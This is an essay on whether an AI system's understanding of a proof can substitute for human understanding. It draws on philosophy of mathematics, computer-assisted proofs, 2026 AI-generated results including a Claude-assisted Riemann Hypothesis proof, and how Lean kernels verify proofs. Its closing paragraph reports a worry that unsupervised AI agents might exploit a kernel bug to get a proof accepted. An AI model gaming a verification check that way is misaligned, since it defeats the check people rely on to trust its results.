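# Can a Non-Human Intelligence's Understanding Substitute for Human Understanding?

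## What is understanding, and what would it mean to substitute for it?

To understand something is to grasp why it is so, not just to know that it is so. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 illustrates the difference. Anyone who can add can start with 1, add 2, then 3, and so on, reaching 5050 after ninety-nine additions. If they make no mistakes, they know that the sum is 5050. They can see why by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on down to 50 with 51. Each of the fifty pairs adds up to 101, and fifty times 101 is 5050. *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026), an essay in defence of pure mathematics, uses a close variant that places the numbers in one row and the same numbers backwards underneath. Each of the hundred columns adds up to 101, so the two rows together make 10,100 and one row makes half of that.

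Someone who has seen the pairing can extend it to other sums and tell where it will fail, which the patient adder, who knows only that the total is 5050, cannot do. For any n, the two rows have n columns that each add up to n + 1, so the sum from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. This gives 500,500 for the sum from 1 to 1,000 without adding the numbers one by one. (The two rows also handle odd n, where simple pairing leaves the middle number over.) The method works because the top row rises by a fixed step while the bottom row falls by the same step, so every column has the same total. It therefore also works for 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 and so on, but it fails for the squares, because 1 + 10,000 and 4 + 9,801 are not equal.

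In ordinary talk, people tend to conflate truth, knowledge, verification and understanding. It is true that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050, and it was true before anybody added them. A child who hears this from a reliable teacher knows it without having done the addition. Verification is establishing that a result is correct, whether or not anyone grasps why, and adding up the numbers does this. Understanding is grasping why the total has to be 5050, which comes from pairing the numbers (1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on). It shows in abilities such as explaining the result, applying the same reasoning to new cases and seeing what depends on what.

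Philosophers who contrast knowledge with understanding usually point to two differences, both of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). First, knowledge can take little effort, while understanding usually takes more work. A person can know that it is raining just by opening their eyes. Second, a person can know a single fact in isolation, but understanding involves a set of connections. Someone can know that it is raining with no idea why it is raining or what rain is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises a stack of facts from a textbook and so may know a great deal but understand very little.

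Understanding is also different from feeling that one understands. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and conspiracy theorists often have it strongly. Truth matters too. If faulty wiring burned the house down, a person who blames an arsonist does not understand why it burned, however coherent their explanation is. Philosophers disagree more about how much falsehood an understanding of a whole subject can contain. Catherine Elgin gives the example of Copernicus, who wrongly claimed that the Earth's orbit is circular but still advanced our understanding of the planets.

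### The verification requirement

Mathematicians have mostly verified results by understanding them. Avigad (2026) suggests in *Mathematical Understanding* that this is how they come to trust an ordinary proof, because spelling out every logical step would take far too long and a single error would invalidate the proof. The practice rests on the verification requirement, which is the demand that someone who understands a result check it before anyone accepts or relies on it. As long as only people could produce difficult proofs, there was little reason to ask who that "someone" had to be.

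Language models are one reason to ask this question now. Developers train these neural networks on enormous amounts of text, first to predict what comes next and then, in many cases, to work through problems step by step. The models can write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose or in code, and Avigad reports that AI systems now produce new mathematical results with only modest help from their users.

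In a formal proof, every step follows a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. The machine checks only the form of the symbols. A mathematician writing in Boston Review formalizes a short argument about mathematics and observes that the letter M could stand for "monkey" or "Manitoba" without affecting the argument's validity.

People, and now language models, write and check formal proofs in programs called proof assistants, of which Lean is currently the best known. Trusting the result means trusting the kernel, the small part of the program that checks each step. A proof can pass this check before any person has followed the argument. Park points to a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had generated a proof that these equations, with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, can develop a singularity (a point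 where the solution breaks down) in finite time, and it released a formalization in Lean. Park argues that one can have every reason to trust such a proof and still lack an illuminating account of why the result holds.

Some people would respond to a result like that by dropping the requirement of understanding, on the ground that a correct formal proof is enough. Others might keep the requirement and let an AI system meet it, provided that the system understands the proof as a good referee would. These positions are easy to confuse because both accept the result without any human understanding it. But only the second involves substitution, which requires one mind's understanding to do a job that another mind's understanding would otherwise have to do. A pocket calculator that returns 5050 makes it unnecessary to understand the sum for that purpose, but it doesn't understand the sum on anyone's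 behalf.

People routinely substitute other people's understanding for their own. Most people who believe a deep theorem have never read the proof and could not follow it. They believe it because others have the reasons for it, which philosophers call epistemic dependence. The dispute is therefore over whether the mind they depend on can be a machine, and making progress on that question requires a clearer idea of what the machine would need to have.

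### What someone who understands can do

The philosopher Alison Hills drew up a useful list in *Understanding Why* (2016). Let p be some fact and q the reason for it. Someone who understands why p, on her account, believes correctly that p and that q is the reason, and in suitable circumstances can do six things:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in their own words;
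3. draw the conclusion that p from the information that q;
4. draw the matching conclusion p′ from q′, where these are similar to p and q without being the same;
5. give the right explanation, q, when told that p;
6. give the matching explanation, q′, when told that p′.

In the case of the sum, p is that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050, and q is that they form fifty pairs of 101. A similar case is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 200. Someone who understands can work out the total of 20,100 from "a hundred pairs of 201", and can explain that total by the pairs when asked for the reason. A pupil who has memorised "because they pair off" can repeat the reason for 5050, and in a thin sense knows why the total is what it is, but may be stuck as soon as the last number changes. Hills concludes that understanding why something is so is more than knowing why it is so. The abilities that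 involve new cases probably matter most, because a good memory can imitate many of the others.

The list doesn't mention human beings or how the abilities come about. It does assume that there is a reason q to grasp, which fits awkwardly with proofs. A proof may have hundreds of steps, and a reader can be sure of each one and still feel they have missed the point.

### Two accounts of understanding a proof

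Avigad has a good example of this. Both 5 and 13 are sums of two squares (2² + 1² and 3² + 2²), and so is their product, since 65 = 4² + 7². This always happens, because

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²,

as anyone can confirm by multiplying out. That is a complete proof, and Avigad thinks it leaves the result mysterious. Where did ac − bd come from? His alternative uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Multiply such a number by its mirror image a − bi and the answer is a² + b², which mathematicians call its norm. The norm of a product is the product of the norms. But a sum of two squares is just the norm of one of these numbers, so multiplying two sums of two squares has to give a third. As far as certainty goes there is nothing to choose between the proofs.

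Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most readers of a proof want to know why its steps come in one order rather than another, and do not think they have understood the proof until they do. Hamami and Morris, in *Understanding in Mathematics*, turn this idea into a definition, on which understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing its plan. They picture a plan as a tree whose root is the intention to prove the theorem. An intention that the prover cannot carry out directly branches into smaller ones, and the branching stops at single inferences. The reader has to recover the shape of the tree ("tracking") and reproduce, by her own reasoning, the decisions that gave it that shape ("rationality").

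Their toy example is the claim that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. For even n, the proof writes n = 2k and gets 2(2k² + 3k). For odd n, it writes n = 2k + 1 and gets 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Both are even, so the claim holds. Tracking the plan means noticing that the prover split the task into two cases and then joined them in a final step. The rationality part means seeing why a sensible person would split it that way, which is easy for anyone who has met the method before. A reader can verify the proof line by line without doing either. The account also makes partial understanding easy to locate, since one can point to the branches a reader has reconstructed and the ones where she is lost.

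Hamami and Morris use a proof that James McKay published in 1959 as an example of one that is easy to verify but hard to understand. The theorem, due to Cauchy, concerns groups, which are systems of elements that can be multiplied, where each multiplication can be undone. If a prime p divides the number of elements in a finite group, then some element other than the identity gives the identity when p copies of it are multiplied together. McKay considers all lists of p elements whose product is the identity, puts lists that are rotations of one another together, and counts. The proof takes a few lines and uses only rudimentary group theory, but nothing in those lines prepares the reader for the idea of counting such lists.

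Avigad, by contrast, treats understanding as having the abilities that let a person reason successfully towards a mathematical goal. A teacher asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems she can apply. Understanding a proof includes being able to outline it, tell its key steps from the routine ones, and explain why a step was natural to try. How the abilities arise is a separate question on this view, and Avigad says explicitly that students, symbolic algorithms, neural networks or whole communities of mathematicians may have them.

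Hamami and Morris regard the two accounts as "perfectly compatible". Theirs describes the process of coming to understand a proof, Avigad's describes the resulting state, and several abilities on his list look like planning abilities. This seems right for human readers but is less clear for machines. Hamami and Morris require the reader to reproduce each decision "by an exercise of her own practical reason". Suppose that an AI system can outline a proof, motivate its steps and adapt it to new theorems, but does so without anything like reasoning from a goal to the means. The system understands the proof on Avigad's account but not on theirs, because it has skipped the reasoning that they think understanding consists in. They could reply that no system could have all those abilities without planning. That may be true, but it is a claim about how such systems work, and someone would have to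 show it.

The essay in Boston Review similarly says that which philosopher one prefers may determine whether AI mathematicians understand as people do, are "intruders from a new epistemic species", or have no need of understanding at all. In practice the choice may matter less, because nobody can watch a plan take shape in another person's head. A teacher checks whether a pupil has understood by asking for an explanation and then changing the problem. Abilities are therefore the evidence on either account, even if only Avigad takes them to be understanding itself.

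Hamami and Morris bring up AI as an author of proofs. They say a reader can sensibly treat a proof from a system trained on human proofs as if a rational planner had written it. The same goes for proofs that somebody found by luck, and later mathematicians came to understand some of Euler's and Gauss's proofs in ways that Euler and Gauss could not have. So the person or system that finds a proof need not be the one that understands it. If an AI system produced a proof blindly, a person or another system might still come to understand it afterwards. Turning a correct but opaque result into one that people understand is called digestion.

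### Five jobs

Whether a machine's understanding can substitute for a human's depends on why we want understanding. We want it for at least five reasons: it lets us certify a result, extend it, teach it, and take responsibility for it, and it is valuable in itself.

The verification requirement is about certifying. A referee who understands an argument knows where it is likely to fail and looks there. Certifying is also the job for which understanding is most obviously a means to correctness, and someone can get a correct answer without understanding, for example by adding up the numbers from 1 to 100.

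Extending a result means using it to get further results, as the pairing gives the sum for every n. A larger example is Bernhard Riemann's work on the zeta function, an infinite sum that turned out to encode the primes. This work made it possible for Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin to prove the prime number theorem in 1896. Avigad asks what "possible" means here, since Riemann had not proved the theorem. He answers that Riemann's work had given mathematicians new abilities.

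A teacher's understanding helps produce understanding in students. Liping Ma asked Chinese and American schoolteachers to solve problems and explain how they would teach them, and argued that the Chinese teachers understood elementary mathematics more deeply and flexibly. Her book influenced American education policy, though people still debate it. Teaching someone to do research is slow, and Park estimates that training a mathematician takes ten to fifteen years, most of it apprenticeship.

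Answering for a result means being able to tell others what it establishes, what it assumes and where it stops applying, and taking responsibility if it fails them. Park gives the example of a bridge that collapses although the mathematics behind it was valid. The useful question then is what the model left out, and someone has to be able to ask it.

Finally, people want understanding for its own sake, and some philosophers count it among the goods that make a life worth living, along with pleasure and close relationships. The mathematician William Thurston noticed that people new to computers would print out the first 10,000 primes and then realize they had wanted understanding rather than a list.

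A machine could take over some of these jobs but not others. Certifying and extending produce results, such as a verdict or a formula, that people can use without sharing the understanding behind them. A person who has never seen the pairing can use n(n + 1)/2 as safely as one who has. If an AI system's verdicts are reliable and its new theorems are true, it seems to have everything those two jobs require. A system can also do one without the other. For example, a kernel that checks each step of a proof contributes nothing to finding the next theorem.

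In teaching, a machine that understands the subject might well replace the teacher, but it cannot replace the pupil, because the aim is for the pupil to understand. The same is largely true when understanding is valued for its own sake. If the aim is for people to understand why the primes behave as they do, a machine's understanding does not achieve it, although one could argue that the machine's understanding has some value of its own.

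Answering for a result is harder to classify because it has two parts. The first is explaining and correcting the result, which any system with the right abilities may be able to do. The second is being someone others can hold to account, and it is not obvious that any amount of understanding gives a machine that standing.

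## Have people accepted results that no human understood?

Since the 1970s, mathematicians have accepted a few theorems whose proofs no individual has checked from beginning to end. Until 2026, somebody understood how each of these proofs was meant to work, sometimes the authors and in one case about a hundred specialists who each knew a part. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. It is the first famous result for which it is unclear whether anyone understands how the proof is meant to work.

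### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border get different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem at the University of Illinois in 1976, with programming help from John Koch.

They started from an idea that was almost a century old. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible. A counting argument shows that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. If that region has only three, merge it into one of them. The map is now smaller, so four colours are enough for it, and when the region goes back in, its three neighbours leave a colour free. Four colours are then enough for the original map, which contradicts the assumption, so a smallest five-colour map can't contain a region with three neighbours.

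In 1879 Alfred Kempe dealt with regions that have four neighbours by recolouring, and thought he had also dealt with those that have five. Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. Appel and Haken replaced the region with five neighbours with a list of well over a thousand larger clusters of regions. They had to show that a smallest map needing five colours would contain at least one of these clusters, and also that it could not contain any of them, because each cluster allows the same kind of shrinking. They did the first part largely by hand. For the second, a computer checked the possible colourings around each cluster, which took more than a thousand hours.

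So people devised the strategy and knew why it would prove the theorem if every case came out right. Nobody followed the cases themselves.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting this proof changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". Earlier proofs had been surveyable, meaning short and clear enough for a person to read through and grasp as a whole. Nobody had surveyed this one, because a computer did the work on the clusters, but mathematicians still called the result a theorem. They believed it partly because a particular machine, running a particular program, had produced a particular output. Tymoczko thought that this amounted to the report of an experiment, and that a theorem of pure mathematics therefore now rested partly on empirical evidence about hardware and software.

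Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Martian mathematicians. Simon, a genius among them, starts by publishing ordinary proofs. Later he omits the proofs of some lemmas, saying that they are too long to include but that he has checked them himself, and eventually he does the same for whole theorems. His colleagues can reconstruct only some of the results, but his prestige is so great that they accept them all under the heading "Simon says". Tymoczko saw no difference in logical form between appealing to Simon and appealing to a computer. He thought the difference was that we have independent evidence that computers are reliable.

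Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had misunderstood why we survey proofs. Teller argued that we survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, and that a correct proof is still a proof even if nobody can survey it. On his view, mathematicians had extended their means of checking proofs without changing the concept of proof. He seems right about the word "proof", but as Tymoczko observed, people now believed a theorem on grounds that none of them had gone through.

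William Thurston explained the unease differently in his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem held, and the computer gave them only the knowledge. He thought their unease had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true or the proof correct. This fits the essay's general view that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly, and that counting theorems is the wrong measure. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the passage expressing this view.

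Some of the doubt was about correctness. When Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the 1976 proof, they gave up, complaining that as far as they knew nobody had verified even the part meant for human readers. Their own 1997 proof follows the same strategy with 633 clusters. Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof in 2005, which left very little room for doubt. But the dissatisfaction remained, as Thurston's diagnosis would predict. According to Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, the Fields Medallist Terence Tao still says that the theorem lacks a conceptually clear proof.

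### Kepler's spheres and the finite simple groups

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture ran into trouble at a different stage. Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Hales announced a proof in 1998. He had reduced the infinitely many possible packings to a few thousand local arrangements and used a computer to show that none of them could produce a denser packing.

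The Indian Express, drawing on Kevin Hartnett's book *The Proof in the Code*, describes a proof consisting of hundreds of pages of mathematical reasoning and extensive calculations. After years of review, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* said they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify it as a whole. The journal published it anyway in 2005.

Hales understood the strategy and could explain it, and the referees knew what each part was supposed to achieve, but there was too much to check. The referees had something close to understanding without verification. Hales responded by using a computer to certify the proof. In October 2026, he said that the formal proof, which his team completed in 2014, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines.

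The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is longer still, and people wrote nearly all of it. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, roughly as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred authors contributed to the proof, which fills well over 10,000 journal pages.

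Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work on classifying the finite simple groups, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. One large part was still missing, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it only in 2004, in about 1,200 pages. By then mathematicians had been using the classification for two decades. Aschbacher has written that the proof almost certainly contains errors, but that any given error is very unlikely to be hard to repair. Only people who understand how the proof works can judge which errors would matter.

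Each part of the classification had at least one person who understood it, and these people could question one another. Everyone else, including group theorists working on a different part, depended on them. Their understanding substituted for other people's on a very large scale, but they were all human. This arrangement is vulnerable because specialists retire and die. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began writing a second, unified proof partly so that the argument would not be lost with the generation that had found it.

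### September and October 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to *Understanding AI*, this was the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. The Navier–Stokes announcement on 8 September concerned a much more prominent problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for each of them since 2000.

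People understood a good deal of the Navier–Stokes result. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that OpenAI named itself as the author of the paper but acknowledged that mathematicians and AI models had produced the work together. Specialists already knew the approach, which eChai's curated news feed *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* traces to a research programme of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted their own papers on the same kind of breakdown in certain fluid equations. Even if the formal proof does not match the written argument, as one preprint says, a community of people already knew what such a proof might look like.

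On 6 October OpenAI released a large number of results at once. Understanding AI puts the number at 706, while Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* puts it at 377. The Indian Express reports OpenAI's own figures as 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. OpenAI says that 300 of the remaining 719 have a formal proof of their main result in Lean. A competent reader still has to check the others.

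Neal McBurnett, who followed the release closely, downloaded all the formal proofs and ran them through a checker. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that they were internally consistent and that he did not understand any of them. A few years earlier, hardly anyone could have verified hundreds of research theorems this way. His check doesn't show how specialists understood the results, though, and some of the manuscripts proved fairly easy to follow. Superinteressante reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University condensed one 49-page argument to half a page within weeks.

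A very long formal proof can also accompany a theorem that people understand well. In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. The code translates a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof, which number theorists have studied for thirty years, so anyone who wants to know why the theorem is true can read the mathematics instead of the code. For the Riemann Hypothesis, in November, only the formal proof was available at first.

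### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns how regularly the primes thin out. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number x. For x = 1,000,000 it gives about 78,628, which is about 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 in this example. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single straight line, apart from one well-understood set of exceptions.

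On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website, along with about 17 million lines of Lean. He said he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a generalization of it. A day later, after checks with several independent programs, the two organisations behind Lean and its main library said they had full confidence in the proof of the original hypothesis.

Alpöge's note is the main evidence about who understood what. Alpöge traces the argument to one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved an analogous statement for number systems built out of polynomials. Stepanov's method counts points by finding a polynomial that is zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, so if it is zero at every point we want to count, there are at most 12 such points. If each point is a triple zero, as 2 is for (x − 2)³, there are at most four. The higher this multiplicity,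 the better the bound. Mathematicians usually test for multiplicity by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so the method is hard to carry over to the primes.

By his own account, Alpöge chose the line of attack. He was already combining two quite different ideas in a toy setting, and he guided the work towards the real situation it resembled. This led him and Claude to consider chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. Each lift in the chain would imitate a further degree of multiplicity. Claude suggested that for a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain should have √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expects this step to astonish other mathematicians the most, and adds that in hindsight it is hard to see what else the length could have been.

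After that Alpöge was less and less able to follow. He writes that once the method had produced a multiplicity of two, he knew they were going to succeed, but he describes himself at that point as "out of my element". He says he has little mastery of the theory of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, which the rest of the argument relies on. Claude compiled the note's timeline of the discovery. In a footnote Alpöge warns that where Claude is the expert, he is more or less paraphrasing a machine-written summary, which "might make zero sense". He also says he is less familiar with the parts where Claude's technical skill made his vague intuitions work. He writes that he is presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

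Little independent evidence supports this division of labour. The generous credit to Claude also benefits Alpöge's employer, which made its stock market debut the same week. He calls the timing horrible and says the cynical reading is false. Still, mathematicians rarely volunteer that they can't follow their own best theorem, and he has no obvious reason to invent gaps in his understanding. The speed of the work also makes those gaps believable. According to the newsletter thezvi, the timeline runs from 6 October, when one of the results appeared in OpenAI's mass release, to 16 November. That gave a person about six weeks to master a difficult theory.

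Alpöge says he published no prose proof because he could not yet write a good one and thought it would be wrong to post a "massive unreadable travesty" that a machine had written. He says he could not bear to wait until he had learned the material. He intends to study the argument, speak about it and write it up properly, and he expects others to simplify it soon.

A footnote to the note says that Alpöge amused himself by letting the machine-written version grow to more than 250,000 pages. Newspapers repeated the figure as the length of the proof. On 23 November he explained on X that it was a joke. He said that he finds large numbers funny and had hoped readers would notice the absurd opening of the main theorem, which states that a number different from one half is either larger or smaller than one half. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he also conceded that the Lean code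 was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*, which goes through the post point by point, makes clear that Alpöge was apologising for the proof's presentation, not questioning the proof, though some readers took the post for a retreat. He also said that he regards arguments like this one as raw material for finding better definitions, and that a proof of the hypothesis ought to be simple. On this view, the argument's difficulty is a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. If so, even someone who had mastered every line would not yet have the understanding Alpöge is after.

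### How mathematicians responded

Few specialists disputed that the result was true. On the first day, before the organisations behind Lean had reported, James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99 per cent in a newspaper article that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes. Hales's referees reached about the same figure only after years of work on the argument itself. Maynard had no readable argument, and his confidence came largely from what he knew about Lean.

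The complaints were mostly about understanding, much as Thurston would have expected. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Radziwiłł said more sharply that mathematics, like the rest of science, is about the question "why?", and that the proof does not answer it at all. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing anything. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects both reactions, along with a milder one from Tao, who observed that there is at least a human author to consult. That is true, but the author would need Claude's help to answer questions on many points.

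Brian Conrad of Stanford made the harshest comment, calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one does not fully understand. His former doctoral student Alessandro Masullo had worked on the same problem for almost twelve years without using AI. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, also of Stanford, posted Masullo's 940-page draft on his blog. Conrad had been reading the draft for months, and he and Masullo had planned to work on it for another year. Conrad said that staying silent would have reinforced the idea that human creativity now needs AI.

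The draft was unfinished, and Masullo himself said it was not ready to submit. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* found a note on page 522 reminding him to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Conrad had told reporters that the proof was credible and had no major gaps, but about ninety people and their AI coding agents then formalized the manuscript and found 293 statements that were false as printed. McBurnett reports that by 30 November they had shown that the whole claim rests on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The draft does not prove that step, so it does not yet establish the hypothesis.

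Masullo had thought about his strategy for twelve years and could explain it to his old supervisor, but it did not amount to a proof. Alpöge had a proof but could explain only some of its strategy. A referee who insisted on understanding first might well have found Masullo's draft more persuasive, as Conrad apparently did, and so backed the wrong manuscript.

In late November and early December 2026, the proof still stood. The physics student Jenny Nielsen attracted much attention by claiming to have found a fatal flaw, but Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, finds that experts think the proof has held up. Mathematicians had begun to shorten the code and write explanations of it with AI's help, and the company Axiom had already extended the method to more cases, conditional on three published theorems. According to International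 Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026), Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the prize's rules date from "a pre-AI era". They require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, so an early decision was unlikely in any case. Bridson called the announcement historic, but Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that the way from there to real understanding would be "long and difficult".

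### What was new

Hamami and Morris picture a proof's plan as a tree of tasks. Appel and Haken could have drawn the whole tree for the four-colour theorem, with a computer check at the end of many branches, and Hales could have done the same for the Kepler conjecture. Nobody could have drawn every branch of the classification of finite simple groups alone, but the specialists could have done it together. Alpöge could draw the root and some of the large branches. If his account is accurate, Claude decided how to divide the work below these, in an area Alpöge did not know well. When he announced the proof, no person knew even the full strategy, and other people could not have filled in the missing parts because nobody outside had seen the argument.

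One could dispute this, since "use a chain of theta lifts to imitate multiplicity" is a strategy, and Alpöge had it. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz judged that Alpöge had played a central role and compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. But a strategy includes some grasp of why its steps should lead to the goal. Appel and Haken knew before they ran their program why success on every cluster would prove the theorem, whereas Alpöge had to rely on Lean, for long stretches of his own proof, to confirm that the steps led where they should.

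The gap may also be short-lived. Head Topics reports that, in an interview recorded before the proof appeared, the mathematician Daniel Litt separated two reasons why people might fail to understand a machine's proof. The explanation may be poor, or the proof may be too complex for a person to get through in a lifetime. Alpöge believes that his proof is poorly explained, and the early success in shortening it suggests that he is right. If so, the Riemann Hypothesis will have been a theorem that nobody understood for a few months or years, even though mathematicians accepted it within about a day.

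Tymoczko's story of the Martians is closer to this case than to the 1976 computer proof he was writing about. The computer worked through cases that people had set for it, while Simon supplied whole arguments that his colleagues could not reconstruct. But the Martians could rely only on Simon's prestige. In November 2026, almost everyone who accepted the Riemann Hypothesis did so because a small program of a much older kind had checked every step, not because Claude or Alpöge said it was true.

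## What does a machine check establish when nobody understands the argument?

When Lean accepts a proof, it establishes that a precisely written statement follows from a few axioms by fixed rules. Nobody has to understand the argument for this to work. But someone has to know that the written statement is the one people care about, because Lean cannot check that.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and it checks proofs using types, which programmers already used to catch mistakes. In many programming languages, every expression has a type. The number 5 has the type "whole number", and a doubling function has the type "takes a whole number and returns a whole number". If someone gives that function a line of text, the types don't match and the language reports an error. Spotting the error doesn't require knowing what the program is for.

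Lean treats each proposition as a type, and each proof of it as an expression of that type, called a term. Proving a theorem therefore means writing a term whose type is the theorem. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that something holds for every whole number is a function that takes any whole number n and returns a proof that it holds for n.

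Suppose the theorem is "if A and B, then B and A". The proof is a function that takes a pair and swaps its halves. The kernel checks it like this:

1. The input has the type "A and B", so its first half is a proof of A and its second half is a proof of B.
2. The output puts the second half first, so it has the type "B and A".
3. The whole function therefore has the type "if A and B, then B and A".
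4. This is the type that the theorem requires, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the author forgets to swap the halves, the function has the type "if A and B, then A and B". That isn't the theorem, so the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel checks a proof that fills millions of lines in the same way, one small expression at a time.

A proof can pass a machine check without explaining why the result is true. One example is a proof that the sum from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. To prove a claim about every whole number, it is enough to give Lean a proof for 0 and a function that turns a proof for any number k into a proof for k + 1. When n is 0, both the sum and the formula give 0. For the function, adding k + 1 to k(k + 1)/2 gives (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is the formula's value for k + 1. This proof is complete, but it doesn't use the pairing that explains the formula, which matches 1 with n,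 2 with n − 1, and so on, so that each pair adds up to n + 1.

Hardly anyone writes long proof terms by hand. People and language models mostly write short commands, such as one that simplifies both sides of an equation, and other parts of Lean turn these into a term. Those parts can be clumsy or unreliable because the kernel checks the finished term. It applies the same test whether Claude hit upon the term by luck or a team planned it for years.

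Terms can also use axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* names the three that underlie Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. One makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. Another, the axiom of choice, provides an element of any nonempty collection. The third lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. An author could add "the Riemann Hypothesis is true" as a fourth axiom and prove the hypothesis in one line. But Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so the addition is easy to spot. The list also shows any use of "sorry", a word that makes Lean temporarily accept a gap in a proof.

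The kernel, like a pocket calculator, verifies results without understanding them. It can't explain a theorem or pick out the step that matters, and if someone alters the theorem slightly, it can only reject the old proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises the worry that one computer is checking another's work. It replies that a language model is statistical and fuzzy, whereas a kernel follows its rules exactly.

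### What people still have to trust

The kernel is a program, and Lean has had bugs, so several groups have written their own kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, compares more than a dozen of them, written in languages that include C++, Rust, Haskell and the typesetting language TeX. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), having many kernels is useful because a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that neither would have caught alone.

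Separately written kernels could still share a flaw in Lean's logic. Two of the newer ones, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These proofs are reassuring, but they are not absolute guarantees. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something beyond that logic, and someone still has to check the proof, presumably with a kernel.

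One anonymous commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) had the impression that bugs in Lean appear only in examples built to exploit them, and thought a wrongly coded statement was a more likely source of error. Another replied that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might well find a bug and exploit it. That reply has some force, because a system that keeps trying until Lean accepts something may find an exploit before it finds an argument. But the exploit would also have to work on kernels that other people wrote in other languages.

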